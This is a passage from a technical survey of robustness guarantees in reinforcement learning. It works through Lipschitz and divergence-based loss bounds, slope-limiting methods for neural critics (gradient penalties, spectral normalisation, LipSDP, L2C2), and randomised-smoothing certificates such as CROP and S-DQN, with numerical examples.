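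Moving the cart by one centimetre reduces the return 20 times as much as shifting the sensor reading by one centimetre. A false reading affects the cart only through the policy and the motor, which together scale the error by 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. Making a policy less sensitive to its sensors can leave it more exposed to pushes. If the agent always outputs zero, for example, sensor errors don't reduce the return, but L_V rises to 9.17 and a push at every step can reduce the return by 908ε.

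The state bound also covers simulator errors, where ε is the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions. Foster and Rakhlin prove the simulation lemma, the counterpart for total variation distance.

Neufeld and Sester's bound on the gap between ordinary and robust values follows from the same sum. Their reward also depends on the next state, which adds L_r·ε to the loss at each step. If the true dynamics are in the Wasserstein ball but not at its centre, the bound doubles, because two distributions in the ball can be 2ε apart. Neufeld and Sester illustrate the result with a game in which an agent bets on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more or fewer heads than the last. With a discount factor of 0.45, the bound is 2.64ε. The agent wins at most 1 per toss and may decline to bet, so it cannot lose more than 1.82 in value. The bound is therefore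 vacuous if the adversary can shift the number of heads by more than 0.69 on average.

### When the bound covers only the critic

These guarantees require slopes of the true Q-function. Suppose instead that training has limited the critic's slope in the action to L_a, and that the critic Q̂ differs from Q^π by at most e everywhere. For any two actions in the same state,

Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, a′) ≤ Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, a′) + 2e ≤ L_a·‖a − a′‖ + 2e.

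The error counts twice because the critic may overrate one action and underrate the other. This raises the bound on the loss at each step by 2e and the bound on the total loss by 2e/(1 − γ). In the numerical example, an error of 0.5 is 0.5% of the range of values, but it raises the bound on the total loss from 10 to 110, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100. For state disturbances, an error of e in the estimate of V^π adds 2γe/(1 − γ) to the bound in the same way.

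The extra term, 2e/(1 − γ), can reflect an actual loss. Suppose γ = 0.99, the reward is 1 if the action is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the state never changes, and the policy always outputs exactly 0. The true Q-function is 100 for actions of 0 or more and 99 for negative ones. A critic that outputs 99.5 everywhere has slope 0 and an error of 0.5. But if the executed action falls below 0 at every step, the agent loses its whole return of 100, however small the shortfall. The bound is L_a·ε/(1 − γ) + 2e/(1 − γ) = 0 + 100, which equals the loss.

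Critic error can cause losses of this size even without a disturbance. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds the loss of an agent that acts greedily on an approximate value function, and extends the result to Q-learning. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) gives the bound as 2γe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the estimate of V∗. For e = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99.

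In the example, the error term is no larger than the slope term only if e is at most 0.05. Because e is the largest error over all states and actions, it cannot be measured by sampling. One way to bound it is through the Bellman error, since the largest value error is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. The Bellman error would then have to stay below 0.0005 everywhere, including where there are no data.

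If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels when we compare two actions. The guarantee depends on how well the critic ranks nearby actions, so a critic with a large but uniform error can still give a useful one. However, proving that the error is uniform is no easier than proving that it is small.

### Discrete actions and the action gap

With a finite set of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, an agent usually takes the action to which the critic assigns the highest value. Let the critic have slope at most L in the state for every action, and let a∗ be its best action in state s, with an action gap g over the second best. If the observation moves by up to ε, the value of a∗ falls by at most Lε and the value of any other action rises by at most Lε. The best action therefore keeps a lead of at least

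g − 2Lε,

and the choice cannot change while 2Lε < g. The certified radius is g/(2L), which is 0.0125 for a gap of 0.5 and a slope of 20.

This rule assumes that the values of two actions move in opposite directions as fast as their bounds allow. In many tasks they rise and fall together, because a good position helps whatever the agent does next. If both values have slope 20 but their difference has slope 1, the choice is safe up to a distance of 0.5, which is 40 times as far as the rule guarantees. A bound on the slope of the difference is therefore more useful than separate bounds on the two values. Methods that compute certified radii for real networks differ in how much of this shared movement they account for.

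The rule uses only the critic, so it holds even when the critic is poor. Suppose the critic for the wheeled robot on the loading dock assigns 60 to turning left and 50 to turning right in every state. The slope is 0 and the gap is 10, so the certified radius is infinite, but the robot will drive off the edge whenever the edge is on its left.

To certify that the chosen action is optimal, we again need a bound on the critic's error, this time relative to the optimal Q-function. If Q̂ is within e of Q∗ and the gap at the observed state exceeds 2Lε + 2e, the chosen action is the best one in the real state. The agent can check this condition while it runs, because the condition uses the gap at the observed state rather than at the unknown real state.

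When the gap is smaller, the choice may change, but the change then costs little if the critic is accurate. Let â be the critic's best action at the observation ŝ. Moving from ŝ to the real state s changes each value by at most Lε, so in s the critic rates â at most 2Lε below its best action. The true loss is at most 2Lε + 2e. By the performance difference lemma, false readings at every step leave the agent at most

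(2Lε + 2e)/(1 − γ)

below the optimal value. This bound holds for continuous actions too, provided the agent always takes the critic's best action. It contains the critic's slope in the state and no slope for the policy.

### A smooth critic with a jumping policy

The bound for perturbed observations, L_a·L_π·ε/(1 − γ), is useful only if the policy has a finite slope, and a smooth critic does not ensure this. Consider a task with a single decision and

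Q(s, a) = −(a² − 1)² + 0.1sa.

The first term has two equally high peaks, at a = −1 and a = 1, with a valley of depth 1 between them. The second term tilts the peaks slightly, so the best action is about 1 for s just above 0 and about −1 for s just below 0. Yet for states between −1 and 1 and actions between −1.1 and 1.1, Q's slope is at most about 1.65 in the action and 0.11 in the state.

The best value hardly changes at the jump, since it is about 0.1|s| on both sides. If the real state is 0.02 and the sensor reports a number just below 0, the agent takes −1 instead of 1 and loses 0.004, which equals 2Lε with L = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. So the bound for greedy agents remains informative even though L_a·L_π·ε is infinite.

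A continuous policy cannot jump across the valley, so at some state it outputs a = 0, where Q is −1, although actions on either side have a value of about 0 or more. Forcing the policy to be smooth can therefore lower the value by up to 1, about 250 times the loss from the sensor error. The same problem arises when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because a smooth mixture of the two routes goes straight into the obstacle.

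The policy would change smoothly if Q had a single, sharply curved peak in the action. In the example, the best action near each peak moves by only 0.0125 per unit of state, which is the tilt (0.1) divided by the curvature (8). Some researchers therefore penalise the critic's curvature as well as its slope. But such a penalty suits the true Q-function only if that function has one peak.

Jumps also occur in standard control tasks. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained agents to swing a pendulum upright, a task whose optimal policy is known to have sharp boundaries. Their unconstrained network reversed the motor's torque across these boundaries. A second network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 4, earned almost the same reward (−157, against −153 for the unconstrained network). It could still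 hold the pendulum upright with an adversarial sensor error of size 0.11 or a delay of a tenth of a second, while the unconstrained network could not.

On the pendulum, smoothness helped a lot and did little harm, unlike in the example with two peaks. Near the upright position, the best torque changes sign with the direction of the lean, and a small torque in between is reasonable. The failure doesn't contradict the bound for greedy agents, since small losses at every step can add up and Q∗ may be steep there. Even here, Barbara and colleagues found that a limit of 3 harmed performance.

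### Bounds from the divergence between policies

Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary chooses each false observation from a permitted set around the real state. They bound the loss without using the slope of any Q-function.

An adversary in this setting can eliminate all of an optimal policy's value. In their example with three states and two actions, one action in each state leads to a reward of 1 per step, so the optimal policy has a value of 100 in every state at γ = 0.99. An adversary that can replace the observed state with any other can make the agent choose the wrong action at every step, which reduces the value to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations.

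Their Theorem 5 limits the loss in terms of how much the policy's action probabilities change. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the action distributions at a real state and at a permitted false one, and let R be the largest absolute reward. The theorem states that the loss is at most

2R · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · D.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. The corrected bound is

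2R · D/(1 − γ)².

The correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and R = 1, but the published theorem is false. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and a wrong action in it gives −1 and leads to a trap that gives −1 per step forever. The policy never takes the wrong action in the good state, but takes it 1% of the time in the trap, where actions have no effect. An adversary makes the good state look like the trap, so D = 0.01. At γ = 0.5, the value of the good state falls from 2 to 1.921. This loss of 0.079 exceeds the published bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

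The corrected bound also follows from the performance difference lemma. For policies with random actions, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) writes the loss from each deviation as the sum over actions of Q^π times the change in probability. This is at most D times the range of Q^π, which is at most 2R/(1 − γ). Summing over all steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

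This bound is useless for a deterministic policy, such as a greedy agent with discrete actions, because D is 0 if the action never changes and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If the policy's output moves by a small distance d, the total variation distance is then about 0.4d/σ. Their Theorem 6 gives twice this figure because its proof omits a factor of one half, so the bound is looser than necessary but still valid.

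In the numerical example, L_π = 2 and ε = 0.01 give d = 0.02, and with σ = 0.1, D is about 0.08. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers R from 1 to 0.5 without changing any loss, so the constant is 10,000. The resulting bound is about 800, although the loss cannot exceed 100. The slope bound is still 10 because we can compare two runs with the same noise, in which the actions differ by only 0.02.

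The divergence bound is so much larger because it in effect uses a slope of about 400 in the action, whereas the example has L_a = 5. Gaussian action noise guarantees that the slope is at most about 400 in any environment.

The divergence bound, however, requires the range of the rewards, the noise level and a limit on how far the policy's output can move. Zhang and colleagues can compute that limit from the network's weights. The bound does not require a smooth environment or an accurate critic. The slope bound requires L_a for the true Q-function, which is unknown for most robots.

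Andam and colleagues refine the divergence bound in three theorems. Theorem 2 replaces the largest divergence over all states with the average over the states the undisturbed agent visits. An engineer can estimate this average from normal runs. The performance difference lemma instead averages over the states the disturbed agent visits, which depend on the attack.

Theorem 3 splits the loss into two terms. The first is the average loss from a deviation in the states the undisturbed agent visits, divided by 1 − γ. This is the term a critic can help bound, and it is at most 10 in the numerical example. The second term corrects for the change in the states visited. It equals the average divergence times 2γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute difference between Q^π and V^π. Even with M = 1, it is about 1,580 at σ = 0.1. If the slope bounds hold everywhere, the lemma makes this correction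 unnecessary.

Theorem 4 uses the Q-function of the agent under attack, but it adds no information to Theorem 2. Its first term is minus the expected advantage of the undisturbed actions over the attacked ones, divided by 1 − γ. By the performance difference lemma, this equals minus the loss being bounded. The second term is twice the bound in Theorem 2. Since the loss never exceeds that bound, the right-hand side of Theorem 4 is at least as large as that of Theorem 2.

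Andam and colleagues say their theorems explain why adding a penalty on policy divergence improves other robust training methods. Theorem 4 is a weak explanation, but their experiments do support combining the penalty with these methods. They tested each agent on the simulated walker Walker2d against 2,328 trained attackers. Under the worst attack, an agent trained with one such method, WocaR-RL, had a return of 185, an agent trained with the penalty alone had 401, and an agent trained with both had 4,444.

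They also turn the bounds into constraints on training and adjust the penalty's weight automatically. With this change, the agent that used only the divergence penalty kept a return of 3,866 on Walker2d, but on Hopper it did slightly worse than before (1,074 against 1,128). The theorems' guarantees do not apply to these agents, because the training procedure estimates the largest rewards and advantages from sampled runs, drops the terms for the change between successive policies, and rescales the constraint's gradient to match that of the return. The penalty can still help where the bound is vacuous, because it reduces how far a false reading moves the action, and the slope bound shrinks in proportion to that distance.

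## Methods that limit a neural critic's slope, and what each ensures

Training can limit a critic's slope through a penalty in the loss or a constraint on the weights. The penalty discourages steep slopes at the inputs where the algorithm computes it, while the constraint enforces a limit at every input. The guarantees in the previous section need either such a constraint or a bound computed from the finished network.

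### Gradient penalties

The gradient penalty comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The Wasserstein version trains the second network, also called a critic, to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest gap in average output between the two sets that a function with slope at most 1 can produce, so the critic's slope must not exceed 1.

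The first Wasserstein networks met this condition by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping led to overly simple functions and made training gradients explode or vanish in a 12-layer network. They instead added a penalty to the loss of the network D:

λ · (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)², with λ = 10.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" penalizes the critic when its gradient norm differs from 1 at random points on straight lines between real and generated images. This two-sided penalty also pushes up slopes below 1. The paper justifies it on the grounds that the optimal critic has a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated images, and along the lines between matching pairs.

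The one-sided penalty, max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)², applies only where the slope exceeds 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends it because it makes training less sensitive to the penalty weight λ.

No property of Q-functions justifies the two-sided penalty. If the best action lies inside the allowed range and Q is differentiable there, its slope in the action is zero at that point. The two-sided penalty would give even a perfect critic a penalty of (0 − 1)² = 1 there. Gao and colleagues use the one-sided form on the critic's action gradient. They apply it only every fifth training step to save time, since training on a gradient requires second derivatives.

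Training balances both forms of the penalty against the critic's fit to its targets, so the slope can exceed 1 even where the algorithm applies the penalty. Suppose the true function is 6.6x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the critic can only learn functions of the form kx. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty gives k = 1.18 for λ = 10 and k = 5.3 for λ = 0.1.

### Steep gaps between samples

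A gradient penalty proves nothing about the slope between samples. Suppose a robot's position lies between 0 and 1, the samples are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the critic is

Q̂(x) = 500 · max(0, x − 0.54) − 500 · max(0, x − 0.56).

A network with two hidden units can represent this function exactly.

| Position | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | rises from 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
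| Slope | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided penalty is zero at all eleven samples, although the slope reaches 500.

The penalty can be lower for a function that is steep only between samples than for the true function. Suppose the true function is 6.6x and the samples are 0.1 apart. A staircase that is flat at every sample and rises by 0.66 in every gap has the correct value at every sample and incurs no penalty, while the true function incurs a penalty of (6.6 − 1)² ≈ 31 per sample. The staircase therefore has the lowest possible loss, although gradient descent may never find it.

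Drawing fresh samples at every step makes them more likely to hit a steep region, but this helps little when the state has many variables. Hopper's state has 11, so a steep region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills 10⁻¹¹ of the space, and a million uniform samples have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it.

*How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (2018) calls the method's reliance on finitely many samples a major problem. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for their learned reward and study where to apply the penalty. For robustness, the relevant inputs include states that a disturbed agent reaches, which may be rare in the training data.

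### Finite-difference penalties

Instead of the gradient, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, penalise the largest change in value near each sampled state. For a critic, their penalty is

max (Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s̃, a))², over all states s̃ within ε of s.

The method uses gradient steps to search for the worst s̃, then updates the network to reduce the difference. The search adds several passes through the network per update, but the method doesn't need second derivatives.

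If the exact maximum at a sample is m², the critic's value cannot differ by more than m between that sample and any state within ε of it. However, the search may miss the maximum. With ε = 0.05, the exact penalty at x = 0.5 in the example above is 25, because the value at 0.55 is 5. But the critic is flat around 0.5, so a gradient search that starts there does not move, and a random start within ε lands on the ramp only one time in ten.

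Even an exact penalty limits how much the critic's value changes, not its slope. Adding the small, fast sine wave from the first section, for example, would make the critic much steeper while barely changing its values. The extra steepness is harmless if only the change in value within ε matters. The penalty also has no threshold, so it discourages variation that the true Q-function has.

Because a smooth critic does not ensure a smooth policy, Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, penalise how much the critic's action gradient changes with the state:

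‖∇ₐQ̂(s + η, a) − ∇ₐQ̂(s, a)‖², where η is small Gaussian noise.

Their analysis generalises the earlier calculation for a peak in the action, where the best action moved by the tilt divided by the curvature. They show that the best action moves by at most M/μ per unit change in the state, where M bounds the mixed state-action derivative and μ is the smallest curvature at the peak. If smoothing the critic reduces μ by a larger factor than M, the policy can become more sensitive to the state.

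Lee and colleagues add a second term to preserve curvature and a third to keep the action gradient consistent between successive states. They note that these terms encourage the desired shape but do not guarantee it. Their bound also assumes a unique best action. In the earlier example with two peaks, M/μ is about 0.0125 on both sides of the switch, but the best action jumps from −1 to 1.

### Spectral normalisation and products of layer norms

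A standard layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function such as the ReLU, max(0, x). The matrix lengthens a difference between two inputs by at most its norm ‖W‖, and common activation functions never lengthen it. Spectral normalisation replaces W with

W / ‖W‖,

so that the layer cannot lengthen any difference. If every layer has this form, the network's slope is at most 1 for every pair of inputs, whether or not they resemble the training data. Multiplying the output by L changes the limit to L.

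The method takes little compute. Power iteration estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose. These estimates approach the norm from below, so the slope may slightly exceed the limit during training, and a certificate requires calculating the norm accurately after training. The limit covers state and action together. If the true Q-function has a slope of 99 in the state and 1 in the action, a limit that allows the state slope also allows a slope of 99 in the action, unless the designer rescales the inputs.

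For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' norms also gives a valid global bound on the slope. Three layers of norm 3 give a bound of 27. But the network can reach this bound only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose three layers each have norm 3. The first multiplies two inputs by 3 and 0.1, the second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 3, and the last returns three times the first number. With ReLUs in between, the output is 0.9 · max(0, x), where x is the first input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.9.

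Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured this looseness in small trained networks. The networks had only two inputs, so they could closely estimate the true Lipschitz constant by computing the gradient on a fine grid.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
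| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

Their improved bound, SeqLip, examines neighbouring layers in pairs to account for some of the misalignment. They also calculate that, if each layer stretches mainly one random direction, the product overestimates by a factor of about π for every activation layer. Critics for robot control often have only two or three hidden layers, so the first rows are more relevant to them than the last. But the test networks had only 20 units per layer, and the ratios may differ in wider networks.

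### Exact constants and tighter estimates

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, each with its own gradient. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard for three layers.

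These results concern the worst case, so good upper bounds on particular networks are still possible. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. LipSDP writes this condition as a quadratic inequality for each unit and combines the inequalities with the weights of all the layers. It then solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to find the smallest number t for which the combined inequality implies that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √t. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the bounds almost equalled the true constants.

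The semidefinite program grows with the network's depth and takes a lot of time and memory to solve. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that a newer method, ECLipsE, gives bounds that are nearly as tight and scales better. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs only matrix norm estimates that take little computation, but its bounds are usually looser.

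A bound for a limited region can be lower still, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the method to compute such bounds. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that algorithms can compute the constant to any accuracy in polynomial time if the region is small enough. In a small enough neighbourhood of most points, no unit of a ReLU network switches between active and inactive, so the network is linear there and its constant is the gradient norm. On large regions, methods that propagate local bounds through the layers give uninformative results.

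Some scalable estimators give no certificate. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) names CLEVER, which extrapolates from the largest slopes in a sample. After training a critic with a gradient penalty, an engineer can still obtain a guarantee by using LipSDP or ECLipsE to compute an upper bound on its slope. The penalty alone does not guarantee a bound, though it may make the computed one smaller.

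### Layers that are Lipschitz by construction

Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest stretch of each layer. The layer may shrink all other directions, and over several layers the network can end up far flatter than its limit. Barbara and colleagues compare it with designs that try to avoid this:

- **Almost orthogonal (AOL) layers** divide column i of a freely learned matrix A by the square root of Σⱼ|AᵀA|ᵢⱼ. The norm is then at most 1, and training tends to bring the other stretches close to 1 too.
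- **Cayley layers** use W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = P − Pᵀ and P is a freely learned square matrix. This W preserves the length of every difference, but computing it requires a matrix inverse.
- **Sandwich layers** include the activation function σ in the constraint. Each computes √2 · AᵀΨσ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and the combined matrix Q = [A B] satisfies QQᵀ = I.

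A Sandwich layer with one unit and one input is constrained so that A² + B² = 1. The size of its slope is at most 2|AB|, which cannot exceed A² + B², so the slope is limited to 1 at every input. Because this limit applies to the whole layer, its weight matrices may have norms above 1. This allows more functions than normalising each matrix separately.

Barbara and colleagues searched for the steepest slopes in policies that play the video game Pong with a slope limit of 10. They found slopes of 2.8 for spectral normalisation, 3.0 for AOL, 6.9 for Sandwich layers and 9.0 for Cayley layers. These are lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constants, because a search can miss the steepest point. The results suggest that with a limit of 10, spectral normalisation and AOL may produce policies that reach less than a third of the allowed slope.

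A network can also learn how to divide its slope limit among its layers. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer a trainable norm and penalises the product of these norms only when it exceeds a target. The product may still exceed the target after training, but it is known exactly and gives a valid, if loose, global bound. The matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which suits disturbances that can shift every sensor by up to ε. The paper applies the method to policies, but it works for critics too.

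### The error forced by a tight limit

A limit below the true slope forces the critic to be wrong. Suppose the true values at two inputs a distance d apart differ by D. A critic with slope at most L can give them values that differ by at most Ld, so its errors at the two inputs must add up to at least D − Ld. At one of them, the error is at least

(D − Ld)/2.

For the steered cart, the true state slope is about 6.6, so the values at positions 0 and 2 differ by 13.2 when the action is zero. A critic whose slope is limited to 1 must be wrong by at least (13.2 − 2)/2 = 5.6 at one of the two positions. More data or longer training cannot remove this error. Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for imitation, where a hard limit can prevent a policy from copying the expert.

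Such a limit also weakens the guarantee on the true return. For disturbed actions, the previous section bounds the loss at each step by Lε + 2e, where L is the critic's slope in the action and e is its largest error. Suppose the true action slope is 6.6 over a stretch of length 2, and ε = 0.01. A perfect critic gives a bound of 0.066, while a critic whose slope is limited to 1 gives a bound of at least 0.01 + (6.6 − 1) × 2 = 11.21. Lowering L below the true slope reduces the first term in proportion to ε, but raises the second in proportion to the length of the steep stretch, which is usually much longer than ε.

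Penalties that push the gradient norm toward 1 do not account for this trade-off. In a Wasserstein network, the value 1 comes from the definition of the Wasserstein distance, but a critic in reinforcement learning has to match targets whose scale depends on the rewards and the discount factor. For the cart with locked brakes and a reward equal to its position, the true slope is 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, while the penalty's threshold stays at 1. At γ = 0.99, a critic with a slope of at most 1 would have an error of at least 99 at one or both of the positions −1 and 1, compared with 100 at both for a critic that always outputs zero.

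The theorems that accompany these penalties therefore do not describe the limit that training imposes. Gao and colleagues' bound depends on the reward's slope and the discount factor, but their penalty contains neither. A correct upper bound on the true slope would be a safer limit because it could never force this kind of error, but computing one requires environment constants that are usually unknown.

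### Local limits

A single global limit must be high enough for the steepest part of the Q-function, such as states near a kerb, even if the rest is almost flat. In *L2C2*, Kobayashi (2022) proposes a separate limit for each small region. For a recorded step from state s to s′, the region is a box centred on s with s′ at one corner. In principle, the slopes of the policy and the value function must stay below that box's limit.

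Nobody knows the right limit for every box, and finding the steepest slope in each is too expensive. Kobayashi therefore samples one state s̃ from the box and adds a penalty to the loss. For the value function, the penalty is proportional to

(V(s) − V(s̃))² / (d + c),

where d is the distance from s to s̃ relative to the size of the box and c is a small constant. The same formula works for a critic with the action held fixed. The weight of the penalty is the same everywhere, but the value function can still be steep where flattening it would greatly increase the training error. This reduces the error that a single tight limit would force, and it also means that no box has a guaranteed limit.

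Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) conclude in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that the original method failed to smooth the policy where smoothing was most needed. One cause is the distance d, the largest relative change in any variable. With 11 state variables, d averages 0.92, so nearly all samples lie close to the edge of the box, where the penalty's weight is almost at its lowest. A second cause is that the method takes an average where the Lipschitz condition requires a maximum. The third affects only the policy, whose measure of change levels off for large differences and so gives training almost no gradient there.

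L2C2-v2, a revised version of L2C2, corrects the distance, replaces the measure of change and gives large penalties more influence. Suppose a batch contains 99 penalties of 1 and one of 10. Averaging would give each penalty 1% of the weight in the update, whereas the new formula gives the largest about 97%. The method still relies on sampled states, so it does not guarantee a bound on the slope across any box of states.

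The shape of the box also determines which disturbances the method covers. If a variable does not change between s and s′, the box has no width in that direction, so the penalty does not limit the slope there. When a robot stands still, this applies to all its position sensors, although their readings may be as noisy as when it moves.

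## Robustness certificates computed from trained Q-networks

Tight Lipschitz constants take a lot of computation to derive from a critic's weights, and loose ones certify little robustness. Randomised smoothing needs only the critic's outputs. The agent adds Gaussian noise to its observation many times, runs the critic on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. The slope of this average has a known upper bound for any network. The guarantee covers the agent that acts on the averages, which may behave quite differently from the original agent.

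### The slope of a smoothed critic

Let the outputs of a trained critic Q̂ lie in an interval of width R. Its smoothed version is

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q̂(s + ξ, a) ],

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every state variable. The slope of Q̃ in the state is at most R/(σ√(2π)), for the following reasons.

1. As in Harder and Peitz's formula for noisy dynamics, we differentiate the density of the noise instead of the function. The slope in any unit direction u is then (1/σ²) · E[ Q̂(s + ξ, a) · (u·ξ) ].
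2. The noise averages to zero, so subtracting a constant from Q̂ leaves the slope unchanged. If we subtract the midpoint of the interval, the outputs have size at most R/2.
3. The average size of u·ξ is σ√(2/π). The slope is therefore at most (R/2) · σ√(2/π)/σ², which equals R/(σ√(2π)).

A critic that jumps from the bottom of the interval to the top reaches this limit exactly.

An ordinary network's output has no fixed range unless we clip it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all true values lie between 0 and 100, so we can clip the critic to that interval without increasing its error anywhere. For σ = 0.1, the slope of the smoothed critic is then at most 100/(0.1 · 2.507) ≈ 399. The action-gap rule then certifies a radius of 5/(2 · 399) ≈ 0.006 when the two best smoothed values differ by 5.

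In general, this radius is 1.25σ multiplied by the gap and divided by R. For a fixed gap, a larger σ increases the radius, but the added noise also smooths the critic more, which usually narrows the gap.

A sharper formula takes account of where the values lie in the interval. Let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed values of the two best actions, rescaled so that the interval runs from 0 to 1. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The certified radius is then

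(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For values of 52.5 and 47.5 this again gives 0.006, but for 95 and 90 it gives 0.018. When the average is near the top of the interval, nearly all noisy copies have high values, so a small shift of the observation cannot change the average much.

### CROP's certificates for single actions

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to certify both the actions and the total reward of Q-learning agents. Its lemma on the smoothed critic gives a slope limit twice as large as the one above, because the proof does not subtract the midpoint. The action certificates use the sharper formula, so the factor of two does not affect them.

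The algorithm for single actions, CROP-LoAct, has to estimate the averages from samples:

1. It draws 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, clips the critic's outputs and averages them for each action.
2. It lowers the best average and raises the runner-up's by Δ = R√(ln(1/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of samples. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and each adjusted value is wrong with probability at most α = 0.05.
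3. If the best action is still ahead, it computes the radius from the adjusted values.

For R = 100, Δ is about 1.22. A gap of 5 therefore shrinks to 2.55, and the radius falls from 0.006 to 0.003. A gap below 2.45 yields no certificate.

The agent also needs these samples when it acts. On the GPUs that Wu and colleagues used, 10,000 runs of the network took between 2 and 9 seconds per decision. Because the certificate applies to the exact average and the agent acts on an estimate of it, sampling error can still change the action near the edge of the certified radius, where the two best averages may be almost equal.

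Wu and colleagues tested agents from up to nine training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, the pole-balancing task CartPole and a highway driving simulator. On Freeway, with pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, an agent trained with RadialRL, a method that minimises a computed worst-case loss, had its largest radius, about 1.6, at σ = 1.0. Agents trained with two versions of Zhang and colleagues' method had radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0. A radius of 1.6 allows every pixel in an 84 × 84 greyscale frame, the usual input for Atari agents, to change by about five of the 255 grey levels.

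Ordinary agents had much smaller radii on Freeway, and more noise did not help them. On Pong, the suitable noise levels were only 0.01 to 0.03. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, the formula gives at most 2.25σ, so no radius at these noise levels can exceed 0.07.

The large Freeway radii may be due more to the game than to the critics. The robust agents kept their scores at σ = 4.0, where the noise is four times the difference between black and white. This may be because they hardly need the picture, since a player who always presses "up" still crosses the road regularly.

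A radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0 also implies a gap of more than 80% of R. One move in Freeway can hardly make that much difference to the true Q-values, because the chicken can usually go up a moment later. Wu and colleagues estimate R from Q-values along sampled trajectories, and if that interval is narrow, a modest gap can fill most of it. The certificate is still valid, because the agent acts on the clipped values, but it is not evidence that the critic is accurate.

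### Averaging values or counting votes

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) criticise CROP's dependence on the range of Q-values. In their example, the smoothed values are 3 and −3, σ is 0.1 and there are 100 samples. The certified radius is 0.007 if the range runs from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if it runs from −3.5 to 3.5. Much of this relative difference is due to the small sample, since with 10,000 samples the radii are about 0.035 and 0.138.

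They also argue that CROP overestimates the radius when the network's real range is wider than the sampled one. This would be true without clipping, but CROP's published algorithm clips every output to the sampled range. A range that is too narrow can make the agent play worse but does not invalidate the certificate.

In their own agent, S-DQN, each noisy copy votes for the action with the highest Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. This is the original form of randomised smoothing for classifiers, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it. The same radius formula applies, with p₁ and p₂ as vote shares, and it needs no estimate of the critic's range.

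If the best action wins 90% of the votes and the other action 10%, the radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.128, about 20 times the radius in the example with a gap of 5. But voting doesn't account for how much better one action is than another. If braking is worse than accelerating by 1 in 60% of the noisy copies and better by 50 in the other 40%, accelerating wins the vote even though braking has the higher average value.

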